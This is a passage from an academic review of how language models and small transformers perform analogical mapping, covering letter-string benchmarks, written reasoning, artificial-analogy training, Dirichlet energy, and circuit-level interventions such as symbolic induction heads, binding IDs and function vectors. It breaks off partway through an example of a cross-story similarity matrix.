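Four of the five models now beat the 51.5% that people in the earlier study averaged with letters two places apart. The failure that began the dispute is therefore not a limit on language models in general. The problems all use one shuffled alphabet and were public before these models appeared, so some may have been in the training data. That alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the models' scores differ widely.

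The scores for one type of problem, repairing a sequence, are more revealing about mapping. In an example from Hodel and West, x l w r t changes to x l w f t, and the solver has to change t j p h g in the same way. Each sequence should move through the new alphabet two places at a time, but one letter breaks the pattern. It is the fourth letter, *r*, in the first sequence and the third letter, *p*, in the second. These letters correspond because they play the same role, even though their positions differ. The correct answer is therefore t j q h g, but a solver who matched letters by position would change the *h*.

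With letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the repair problems, although it averaged about 75% on the other five types. GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Kimi-K3 48%. GPT-5.4's lowest score on any type was 93%, so it solved at least that many of the repair problems. Position cannot explain GPT-5.4's success. But a model could label *p* as out of place from the second sequence alone, so the result doesn't rule out separate labelling.

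The low scores are also ambiguous. In the 2025 reply's experiment, GPT-4 with code failed all ten repair problems of this kind, but every answer followed another rule that the example allowed. Qwen3.8-27B may have done the same, and Long and colleagues would have marked such answers wrong because they accepted only exact matches. A change of position also cannot fully explain the difficulty, because repeated letters occur in different places in the two sequences too, and even GPT-3 could remove them.

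### Mapping carried out in writing

GPT-5.4 did better when it reasoned more. With letters one place apart, its accuracy was 89.3% at the low effort setting and 99.2% at the high one. Most of the earlier tests had asked for an immediate answer, which mainly tests what the network can compute in one pass, or a few. Written reasoning lets the network also use the text it has produced, so GPT-4's 21.7% and GPT-5.4's 99.2% measure different things.

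The difference matters because a language model sends information through its layers once to produce each token, then adds the token to its input and runs again. If a model has 100 layers, a chain of steps that each depend on the last can be at most 100 layers long before the model writes anything, however long the problem is. If the model writes 50 tokens first, the chain can be up to 50 × 100 = 5,000 layers long. The text also stores intermediate results, which every later pass can use.

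Webb and colleagues print in full one answer from GPT-4 with code that shows such a chain. The problem was to change k w b f in the way that q a h v changes to q a h m. GPT-4 first used code to convert the letters of the two source strings to their positions, which gave 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 (counting from zero). It then wrote that only the last item changes, moving two places. Finally it moved *f* two places, to *t*, and answered k w b t. In ten other problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. In nine of them it assumed that the interval was one, without using code to check, and answered incorrectly. In the tenth it checked the interval and answered correctly.

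A model could map water onto heat in the same way. It could write that the pressure difference matches the temperature difference, and therefore that the beaker corresponds to the coffee. With that sentence now in its input, it can write that the coffee is already matched, so the vial must correspond to the ice cube. Then it can copy the causal statement about water, replacing each term with its match. Each sentence requires only a small comparison, but together they apply parallel connectivity and the one-to-one constraint and produce a candidate inference. The model can also drop a pairing that fails and start again, which SME's greedy merging cannot do once it has accepted a cluster.

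A network can also turn graded similarity into identity by writing. If the heat description uses *conduct*, the model can write that conduction is a flow of heat. Both descriptions then contain the word *flow*, as they would after re-representation in SME. The model may judge the two relations alike by comparing vectors, but later steps can use the matching words.

The network still has to choose a sensible next step, and being able to write a mapping doesn't guarantee a better answer. Musker and colleagues tried several prompts that asked Claude 3 to reason in writing and saw little benefit. A model may also reach an answer before writing correspondences that fit it. Researchers can test for this by editing the text partway through. If a model has written that the beaker corresponds to the coffee, they can change "coffee" to "ice cube" and let it continue. If the written mapping controls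 the answer, the vial should now correspond to the coffee, and the inference about heat should change. If the final answer stays the same, the model has either corrected the edit, which should be visible in the later text, or reached its answer without relying on what it wrote.

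## Small transformers trained on artificial analogies

Large language models are trained on so much text that no one can be sure a given comparison isn't in it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, using two sets of entities that share the same pattern of relations.

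### One pattern, two sets of entities

Suppose one set contains Ann, Ben and Cal, and the other contains Dee, Eve and Flo. Every ordered pair within the first set gets a randomly chosen relation label, and the second set copies the labels. The network learns to supply the last item in three kinds of fact:

| Kind of fact | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| One relation | Ann, r1, Ben | Dee, r1, Eve |
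| Two relations in a row | Ann, r1, r2, Cal | Dee, r1, r2, Flo |
| Cross-set pair | Ann, f, Dee | |

The token f means "the counterpart of". Training includes all the single relations but leaves out some of the other facts. If it leaves out "Cal, f, Flo", the test is whether the network completes "Cal, f" with Flo. The names are arbitrary tokens, so Cal and Flo share only their places in the two patterns.

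The default setup has 20 entities and 10,000 possible relation labels, and the transformer has one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. Each set then has 10 entities and 90 relations. Minegishi and colleagues hold out a tenth of the 10 cross-set pairs, which is one pair. They average over three training runs, so an accuracy figure for this setting could be based on only three test questions. Their appendix on training settings gives no other number of entities. Another appendix describes the main text as using 50 entities per set, which would still leave only five held-out pairs.

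The network probably doesn't find the tenth pair by elimination, although that would also work once the other nine are known. Flo never follows f during training, so training lowers the probability of Flo after f, and the network has to overcome that to answer correctly.

The large number of labels makes the relations unusually easy to match. When 90 relations draw their labels from 10,000, repeats are rare, so nearly every label occurs once in each set. For example, the label r1 links only Ann to Ben and Dee to Eve. Corresponding relations have the same symbol, as in SME, so the task never requires recognizing that two different relations are similar, and a single label is enough to identify two pairs of counterparts.

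### Memorising, composing and mapping

The network first memorised the training facts. It then answered held-out questions with two relations in a row, which Minegishi and colleagues call compositional reasoning. It completed held-out cross-set pairs only later.

The middle stage may involve less reasoning than its name suggests. In "Ann, r1, r2", the label r2 nearly always leads to Cal or Flo, and Ann's set determines which, so the network can answer without working out that r1 leads to Ben. This shortcut doesn't work for "Cal, f", because f follows every member of the first set and the answer depends on Cal's role.

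The last stage was also the most fragile:

| Change | Effect on held-out cross-set pairs |
|---|---|
| More entities | Learning takes much longer |
| Only 100 relation labels | The network never learns them |
| 1,000 relation labels | The network learns them and later loses the ability |
| 90% of cross-set pairs held out | The network never learns them |
| Many relations removed from the training facts | The network never learns them |
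| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 instead of 0 | Learning is faster |
| Weight decay of 1 | The network never learns them |
| Vectors of 64 numbers | Learning almost never succeeds |
| Vectors of 512 numbers | Learning is harder than with 128 or 256 |

Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's weights, often helps networks generalise. Compositional reasoning persisted even under the strongest penalty, and it improved steadily with width. Deeper networks did worse on cross-set pairs at first, but did well once Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate. Poor tuning might also explain the trouble with wide networks.

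The network fails with 100 labels even though the facts still determine the answer. Labels repeat, but a random pattern of 90 relations almost certainly has only one perfect match with its copy, and a program that compared whole patterns could find it. The network seems to need labels that nearly identify a role by themselves.

### Dirichlet energy

To see what changes inside the network, Minegishi and colleagues measured how far apart counterparts are in the embedding space. Their measure is the Dirichlet energy,

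E = Σ A(i, j) · |h(i) − h(j)|²

where h(i) is the embedding of entity i, and A(i, j) is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every ordered pair, so each pair of counterparts counts twice.

Put Ann at (0, 0) and Ben at (0, 2), and consider three places for Dee and Eve:

| Dee | Eve | Shift from Ann to Dee | Shift from Ben to Eve | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
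| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 2) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 2 × (100 + 100) = 400 |

In the first and third rows, a single shift takes every entity to its counterpart, yet the energies differ by a factor of 100. The second row has the same energy as the first, but no single shift does this. Low energy therefore means that counterparts are close together, not that the two sets have parallel arrangements. Halving every vector would also cut the energy to a quarter without improving the alignment.

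The energy fell substantially before the network began to complete held-out pairs, and rose again when the network with 1,000 labels lost this ability. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the two sets were disordered before training and had matching arrangements afterwards. The energy alone was not enough to establish this change.

### Adding a learned vector

Minegishi and colleagues propose that the trained network completes "Cal, f" in three steps:

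1. At the position of f, attention retrieves the vector for Cal.
2. The network adds it to the vector for f.
3. The sum is close to the vector for Flo, so the network outputs Flo.

If the training pairs have set f to (1, 0) and Cal is at (4, 1), their sum is (5, 1). The answer is correct if the relations within each set have placed Flo near that point. This is the same parallelogram as with word-vector differences, except that the difference has its own token.

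Two measurements fit this account. Attention from f to the source entity increased before the answers improved. The cosine similarity between f and the step from source to target rose along with the answers, for both training pairs and held-out ones. (For the target, this measure uses the vector that the network compares with its output, which is separate from the target's input embedding.)

A good shift f should also leave relations unchanged, so that Dee is related to Eve as Ann is to Ben. Minegishi and colleagues trained a probe that scores a pair of entities as h(i)ᵀ W h(j), where W is a learned table of weights. If the product is zero whenever f is on either side of W, adding f to both h(i) and h(j) doesn't change the score. Their measure of the interaction between W and f fell from 0.624 to 0.108 during training, although the probe was only 81.1% accurate.

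Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is mainly correlational and that stronger causal tests remain to be done. One such test would replace the vector for f with the average step between training pairs. If the network works by addition, it should still answer correctly after this replacement, but it should fail if the vector is replaced with a random one of the same length.

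### Gemma 2, layer by layer

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two pretrained language models from Google, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The prompt described two groups of three entities, writing each relation label (a or b) between the two entities it links:

| Label | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| a | from e1 to e2 | from e6 to e4 |
| b | from e1 to e3 | from e6 to e7 |

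It then paired e1 with e6 and left the model to fill in the partner of e3.

The answer is e7, because e3 and e7 both follow b. The smaller model gave it a probability of 0.74. The researchers tracked the answer through the network with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to each layer's vectors. In the later layers, the Dirichlet energy between counterparts fell and the probability of the right answer rose quickly. Llama models showed a similar pattern, and with more entities the answer emerged in later layers.

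This resembles what happened in the small network, with layers in place of training steps, but it doesn't show that Gemma adds a vector. The model could instead find the label before e3, look for the same label in the other group, and copy what follows it. It could also use position, since e3 and e7 each come last in their group.

The order of the text also limits what the energy can show. Gemma processes the first mentions of e1, e2 and e3 before it reaches the second group, so the vectors for those mentions can't depend on that group. If these vectors end up close to the vectors of their counterparts, the model must have labelled the roles in each group separately. Only the later mentions could record a correspondence between the groups.

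The result also depended on the format. When the prompt used the same style of symbols as the artificial task, the probability of the right answer fell to 0.27. When the researchers removed the angle brackets and the letter *e* from the entities' names, it fell to 0.09. In both cases the model gave a higher probability to 6, the counterpart that had just appeared.

In a test on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language, the energy between the source pair and the correct option also fell before the answer emerged. But the researchers describe this measurement only for the correct option. If the energy fell just as much for the wrong options, the drop would not be evidence about the analogy.

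### A stored shift and a search

The small network finds correspondences during training. Training on the relations within each set gradually moves the embeddings until one shift connects the sets, and the network stores the result. When it later reads "Cal, f", it retrieves a vector and adds another. SME and PAM instead search for a mapping when they are given two analogs they have never compared. The small network could not do this for a new entity, because the entity would have no trained embedding.

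The addition also treats each entity independently, so it could map both Ben and Cal to Flo. Any one-to-one pattern has to come from the arrangement that training produced. A third set needs its own shift. Minegishi and colleagues divided 100 entities into two, four or five sets, with a separate mapping token for each set after the first. The networks learned the mappings in every case, fastest with five sets of 20.

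Still, the network does more than store the pairs it has seen. It aligns Cal with Flo, a held-out pair that training never links directly, so the alignment has to come from relations within the two sets. Consistent with this, accuracy on held-out pairs fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the copied labels with random ones. This sensitivity is a problem for real analogies, in which the two sides rarely match perfectly.

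Real analogies also lack a token that marks the mapping. In a version without f, the network read three entities from the first set and two from the second, and had to supply the second set's third entity. It could learn the task, but with more difficulty, and its accuracy levelled off at a lower value. The order of the list still paired the third entity of one set with the third of the other, much as the format of a four-term analogy pairs its terms.

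### Carrying a property over

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, use "analogy" for a different inference. For example, chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and sofas are furniture, so chairs are probably furniture too. A network can draw this conclusion just by treating chairs and sofas as alike, without using roles or a mapping between systems.

They prove that this can happen in a simplified one-layer transformer. The embeddings of *chair* and *sofa* start out perpendicular. Because "resting" is the right answer for both, training pulls the vectors that the network computes from them in the same direction, until their cosine similarity is close to 1. If the network then learns to answer "furniture" for *sofa*, it also answers "furniture" for *chair*, because the two vectors are almost the same.

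The order of training therefore matters. Suppose the network first learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture. The two vectors move towards different answers and stay nearly perpendicular. Learning afterwards that a sofa is also for resting comes too late to align them. The proof assumes that only the last part of the network changes in this second phase, which makes later alignment impossible, but experiments that trained the whole network gave the same result. The percentages of correct conclusions were:

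| Model | All facts together | Similarity first | Property first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2, artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the last three models, which were already pretrained, on everyday facts such as those about chairs and sofas. The pretraining data probably included the conclusions, so the models' scores don't measure inference alone. But prior knowledge can't easily explain why the order made such a difference.

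Xu and colleagues also apply their account to chains, in which A leads to B and B leads to C. GPT-2 completed the chain from A to C in 99.7% of cases when its training included statements that B is B, and in none when it didn't. These statements align A with B, because both then lead to the answer B. Minegishi and colleagues' network could apply two relations in a row without such statements, but its training included most of the two-relation facts, and its labels made the shortcut through r2 possible.

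### Alignment with no known pairs

A network can sometimes align two sets without training on any examples that pair items across them. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic in two "languages" that shared no tokens, not even the symbols for operations. The numbers ran from 0 to 112, then wrapped around to 0.

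Addition alone can't identify the numbers. On a five-hour clock numbered 0 to 4, doubling every number turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true. Doubling preserves every addition fact, so 1 in one language could correspond equally well to 2 in the other. With 113 numbers, 12,656 such relabellings preserve addition. Taking the larger of two numbers (max) rules out every relabelling except the correct one. For example, doubling turns max(2, 3) = 3 into max(4, 1) = 1, which is false. Subtraction identifies only zero, because any number minus itself is zero.

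What the networks learned followed this analysis closely:

| Operations in training | Numbers identified | Cosine similarity of counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.015 |
| Addition and subtraction | Zero | 0.792 for zero, 0.032 for the rest |
| Addition and maximum | All | 0.843 |

Training on a second copy of addition under another name made no difference, so extra training was not the cause. The alignment also affected later learning. The researchers trained a classifier in one language to detect whether a sum was 1, then tested it in the other. It scored 77% when the transformer had been trained on addition and maximum, and 49% when the transformer had been trained on addition alone, where guessing would score 50%.

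Riemenschneider and Frank also found that the two languages used nearly the same eight-dimensional region of the network's vectors, even when the two languages' numbers weren't aligned within it. Removing one language's region almost destroyed the network's ability to add in the other. Showing that a network uses a shared region is therefore not evidence that the correspondences are shared.

This result is stronger than the one from nine known pairs and shared relation labels, because the alignment came from the pattern of relations alone. The alignment was still incomplete, though. With addition and maximum, reading an answer directly in the other language gave the right number only 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. As in the small network with f, the alignment took a whole training run to form.

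### Similar arrangements in different directions

Dats (2026), in *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, designs a network so that the two items in each example pair of a problem differ by the same shift. Pretrained language models don't seem to relate distant subjects in this way. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in Celsius, such as 1 °C and 100 °C.

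If adding the same vector f to every water word's vector gave the vector for its temperature, the difference between the vectors for icy and boiling water would equal the difference between those for 1 °C and 100 °C, because f cancels in the subtraction. Corresponding differences would then have a cosine similarity of 1. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the average was 0.07.

The two subjects did have similar arrangements. Cowley and colleagues measured how similar each step was to every other step within its own subject, then compared the two tables of similarities. The tables had a rank correlation of 0.62, while random pairings of words and temperatures averaged 0.31. A rotation, which changes directions but not similarities, would fit these results better than a shift. Two models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results, as did metaphors such as "argument is war". But when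 they compared professions role by role, matching doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, only 2 of 10 pairs of professions scored higher than random pairings.

These vectors represent the words' general meanings, so a model could still use a shift within a particular prompt. The researchers also supplied the correspondences themselves and did not test whether the models use the matching arrangements to produce answers.

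## The internal mechanisms of pretrained language models

The matching arrangements that Cowley and colleagues found could help a model draw an analogy, but their existence doesn't show that any model uses them. Other researchers have examined, and often changed, the internal states of pretrained models while the models process a prompt. Their results concern three different things that are easy to confuse:

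| What a state contains | In the water and heat example | Support from interventions in pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| A vector for a relation | "Higher than", without the things it links | Yes |
| A variable bound to a token | The beaker is where the flow starts | Yes, in simple patterns and lists |
| A correspondence between two structures | The beaker goes with the coffee | No, only correlations |

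A model with relation vectors and bound variables could solve many analogies by labelling each analog separately. Its method would meet the definition of a mapping procedure only if it recorded a correspondence between the analogs.

### An ABA problem in three steps

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how models complete ABA and ABB patterns, the same rules that earlier experiments gave to infants and to networks with a relational bottleneck. A prompt contains two complete examples and one incomplete one:

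| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac | ilege | iac |
| Example 2 | ptest | yi | ptest |
| Query | ks | ixe | ? |

The answer is *ks*, but under the rule ABB it would be *ixe*. The tokens are random pieces of words, so associations between them don't help. The main model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 95% of these problems correctly. It has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads do most of the work:

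1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second *iac*, they compare the token with those before it and attend to the first *iac*, because the two match. They then copy back the place of that token in the example, not the token itself. The result amounts to "same as the first", which is the variable A. The second *ptest* gets the same variable.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third item of each example, where the variable is A, and predict A again.
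3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They look for the item in the query that is bound to A, attend to *ks*, and copy it to the output.

The abstraction heads work much like the Abstractor, except that nobody designed them to. The symbolic induction heads are named after ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Symbolic and ordinary induction heads are different sets of heads, and the scores for the two functions had a correlation of only 0.11 across all heads in the model.

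### Changing the variable but not the token

To test this account, the researchers copied the output of individual heads from one prompt into another. They built the pairs of prompts so that the variable differed but the tokens at the important positions did not:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
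| Donor (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Each example ends in the same token in both prompts, and both prompts have the same answer. Copying a state that stores *iac* or *ks* should therefore change nothing, whereas copying one that stores the variable should replace A with B, so that the later heads retrieve *ixe*, the second token of the original query. The model can't get *ixe* by copying the donor's answer, because it is the wrong answer to both prompts.

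For the retrieval heads, the donor prompt has the same rule as the original, but its query is *ixe ks*. The two prompts now share the same variable but have different answers, so copying should have an effect only at heads that carry the token.

The score measures how far the intervention moves the model from one answer towards the other. Suppose the model gives *ks* a logit (its score before conversion to a probability) of 10 and *ixe* a logit of 6. After copying, the logits are 9.5 and 6.5, so the gap has shrunk from 4 to 3 and the head scores 1. The odds of *ixe* against *ks* have risen by a factor of e, about 2.7, but the model still answers *ks*.

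The strongest single abstraction heads scored about 0.5, the strongest symbolic induction heads about 1, and the strongest retrieval heads about 1.2. Copying everything that a layer added at one position had larger effects, up to about 1.5 for variables and 5 for tokens. Single heads therefore shift the answer modestly, as one would expect if many heads share each step. The effects appeared at the predicted positions and in the predicted order of layers. Yang and colleagues counted only heads whose scores passed a threshold that gave less than a 5% chance of even one head in the model passing by luck.

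They then removed heads, starting with the highest-scoring. For each of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, had this effect only when almost no heads were left. The model therefore needs these heads for the task, although it may use them for other tasks too.

The contents of the heads' outputs also fit the account. The researchers measured how similar the outputs were across many prompts and correlated the results with two predictions, one in which prompts with the same variable are similar and one in which prompts with the same token are:

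| Output of | Same variable | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads evidently keep some information about tokens. But a simple classifier trained to read the variable from a head's output on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, for both abstraction and symbolic induction heads. Part of each head's output must therefore represent the variable in the same way regardless of the token.

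This is stronger evidence than most of what precedes it. The interventions copied the heads' outputs unchanged, so they avoided the danger Sutter and colleagues identified, that a fitted transformation could itself supply the algorithm. The variables also carry over to new tokens, and the same token gets a different variable when its role changes.

### Position in place of a correspondence

None of these results shows that the model computes which elements correspond. In both rules, the first token always stands for A and the second for B, so "variable A" means "first place in the example".

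Position also links the examples to one another. Yang and colleagues used longer rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to test two explanations of where symbolic induction heads attend. The heads might attend to positions that follow the same variable, as ordinary induction heads attend to positions that follow the same token, or they might attend to the same position within each example. The query and key vectors, which determine attention, fitted the second explanation better, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.73, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the first. The heads therefore appear to match the examples by position, pairing third with third. The layout of the prompt supplies these correspondences, much as the format does in a four-term analogy.

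The abstraction heads mostly compare tokens within a single example, which is separate labelling. It isn't wholly separate, because the heads' attention was more sharply focused in the second example than in the first. But the task has no competing correspondences, so it can't test whether strengthening one correspondence would weaken another. A better test would list the elements of each example in a different order and state their relations explicitly, so that matching by position gives the wrong answer.

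When the model answered correctly, the similarities among the symbolic induction heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.63 with the pattern predicted by the variables, compared with 0.49 when it answered wrongly. If the wrong variable caused nearly every error, the correlation should have fallen much further, so some errors probably occur later, when the model retrieves the token.

### Thirteen models and two harder tasks

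Yang and colleagues repeated the interventions in 13 models from four families. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models solved the ABA and ABB problems almost perfectly with ten examples and had the three groups of heads in the expected order. The four versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, did poorly. They had symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

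The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B on letter strings and on pairs of words. In the letter strings, *i j k* becomes *i j l* by moving the last letter forward, while *j k l* becomes *i k l* by moving the first letter back. Among the word pairs, *lazy* and *idle* are synonyms, while *energetic* and *idle* are opposites. The two word pairs end in the same word, and the two letter strings end up with the same first and last letters. At those positions, the researchers could again copy states between prompts that had the same token but different rules. Heads with all three functions appeared again, in the same order of layers. The same heads did not always serve both rules, though:

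| Correlation between a head's scores for two rules | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Forward and back in the alphabet | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonym and opposite | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |

The word pairs fit the account least well. Heads that moved the model towards synonyms tended not to move it towards opposites, and the strongest abstraction heads scored only about 0.06 for opposites and 0.14 for synonyms. It's also unclear what the variable would be. In an ABA pattern, a token can be "the same as the first", but in *lazy : idle*, a head could record at most that *idle* is a synonym of the word before it. Because that is a relation, these interventions may be moving a relation vector rather than a variable like those in the ABA problems.

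Retrieval isn't enough for the letter strings either, because the answer contains a letter that isn't in the query. The researchers found that the feed-forward parts of the network (those that process each position separately) had their main effect after the retrieval heads. The model seems to retrieve a letter first and then change it to its neighbour.

### When these variables appear

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three steps in three model families as the number of examples grew. The causal contribution of individual heads rose up to eightfold between one example and ten, but the circuit was functional well before the models became accurate. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples changed the models' answers as well as their logits, raising accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example and from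 1% to 56% on prompts with none.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds related heads in a different task, in which three models of three to four billion parameters learn from examples to sort items into two classes. It describes these heads as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". Like symbolic induction heads, they match by category instead of by token.

Small networks make it easier to study why models develop such heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems with a single example. Their transformers developed abstraction heads but neither of the other groups. Instead, the networks applied the rule by rotating the vector at the final position by an amount that depended on the rule. This rotation moved the right token into the part of the vector that determines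 the output.

Li and Webb tested for variables by changing the third token's vector. They subtracted its average value over ABA problems and added its average over ABB problems, then counted how often the answer switched to the one that ABB requires. This flip rate depended on how varied the training data were:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
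| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more, two rules | Close to 100% |

The network with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems even though its flip rate was 5%, so it probably relied on some other method. In another experiment, every token had a fixed role in training, so networks could learn which tokens were As and which were Bs. They solved nearly all problems in which tokens kept their roles, but their flip rate was close to zero. With a vocabulary of 100, they failed when tokens switched roles.

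The same study weakens the argument that attention gives transformers a special advantage in analogy. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. The comparison is limited because the plain network has no separate vector for each token, so the researchers had to add the difference between the rules to its entire internal state. The flips show that this state represents the rule independently of the tokens, but not how the network uses it, which Li and Webb leave as an open question.

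### Binding an entity to its attribute

The retrieval step works only if the model has bound A to *ks*. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described a mechanism for this in 2024, which they called binding IDs. Suppose a prompt lists "Alice, friendly, Bob, tall" and then asks about Bob. The model adds one arbitrary vector, **b**₁, to the vectors for *Alice* and *friendly*, and another, **b**₂, to those for *Bob* and *tall*:

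| Entity | Attribute |
|---|---|
| Alice + **b**₁ | friendly + **b**₁ |
| Bob + **b**₂ | tall + **b**₂ |

To answer, the model finds the identifier on *Bob* and looks for the attribute with the same identifier. If an experimenter swapped the identifiers on the two attributes, the model should call Bob friendly. Feng and Steinhardt's evidence came from interventions like this in pretrained models. Li and Webb also found the mechanism in their small networks, where the flip rate was 100% when any token could appear with any other and 44% when tokens had fixed roles.

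Binding IDs serve the same function as synchronised firing in LISA. They also seem to avoid Hummel and Holyoak's objection to multiplying vectors, because *Alice* + **b**₁ still resembles *Alice* + **b**₂. If the model added the whole list into one vector, it would be impossible to tell which identifier belonged to whom. Yang and colleagues point out that the mechanism depends on a separate vector for each token.

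These identifiers link things within one situation, so they aren't correspondences between situations. But a model could also use them to record a correspondence, by giving the beaker and the coffee the same identifier. If it does, swapping the identifiers of the coffee and the ice cube should change which one the model matches with the beaker, but none of these studies tried this.

### Vectors for relations

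A function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents what a set of examples has in common. To find one for "opposite", researchers give a model prompts with pairs such as *hot* and *cold*, then shuffle the answers so that the pairs no longer show any relation. They take each attention head's average output from the intact prompts, insert it while the model processes the shuffled ones, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The function vector combines the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

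Wessel injected function vectors into prompts that had no examples, which raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vectors largely replaced the symbolic induction step, but they worked only if the retrieval step was intact. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a head's score for symbolic induction correlated at 0.86 with its contribution to function vectors. In ABA problems, the two methods found essentially the same heads.

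There is therefore good causal evidence for function vectors, but they encode more than the relation. When Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, presented the same two concepts, opposites and categories, in three superficially different forms, the function vectors changed with the form. They obtained more stable vectors, which they call concept vectors, by summing the outputs of the three attention heads whose activity best reflected the concept across all three forms.

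*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the two types of vector in more models. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by question format and were nearly identical within a format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while concept vectors clustered by concept across formats. Part of this difference follows from the method, because the researchers chose the heads for function vectors by their causal effect and the heads for concept vectors by how well they represented concepts. Still, the comparison shows that the heads with the most influence on the answer need not hold the most general representation of the relation.

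In the ABA experiments, Yang and colleagues' classifier transferred to new tokens, but the prompts always had the same layout. Since the symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that produce function vectors, their variables may also depend on the layout. Reading the variable from one format and testing it on another would settle whether they do.

### Finding a relation and applying it

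Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied four-term analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only problems where the model knew both facts. They also excluded problems it could solve without "Jane Austen" or without the first pair, which removes many answers that come from association alone. For each model, they compared 500 problems it solved with 500 it failed.

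The researchers traced how information moves through the model by preventing the last token from attending to an earlier token in a band of layers. Blocking attention to *Persuasion* made little difference. Blocking attention to *Jane Austen* or *1984* in the middle and upper layers hurt performance considerably, so the model apparently gathers the information it needs from the first pair at that pair's second term, *Jane Austen*.

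They also copied the vectors at these positions into another prompt that made the model describe them in words. When the model had answered wrongly, the vectors still contained facts about the individual names but contained the relation ("author of") much less often.

Two interventions tested whether the models had failed to find the relation or failed to apply it. In problems with three relations, the researchers first replaced the opening pair with one from a problem that the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector for the second term into the word "as", which stands between the pairs:

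| Share of errors corrected | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By copying, among the remaining errors | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is a separate difficulty for the models, whereas people usually apply a relation easily once they have found it. The copying does suggest that the model had encoded the relation but failed to pass it on. However, the percentages come from whichever combination of layers worked best, and the model had previously got all of these problems wrong, so even an irrelevant change might have corrected some. Copying a vector from a pair with a different relation would show how many problems such a change corrects.

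These experiments provide causal evidence about relation vectors but, like other work on four-term analogies, they don't test mapping.

### Alignment between stories

Lee and colleagues came closer to studying mapping, using 360 questions about short stories. The model had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a source story. The wrong option shared many nouns with the source, and the right one shared few. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same story when the options were swapped.

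The researchers compared every token in the source with every token in each option by cosine similarity, which gives a cross-analog similarity matrix. They then counted mutual best matches, meaning pairs of tokens that are each more similar to the other than to any alternative. Dividing this count by the number of tokens in the shorter story gives the Mutual Alignment Score. Here is an invented example with two tokens in each story:

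| | coffee | ice cube |
|---|---|---|
| beaker | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| vial | 0.6 | 0.4 |

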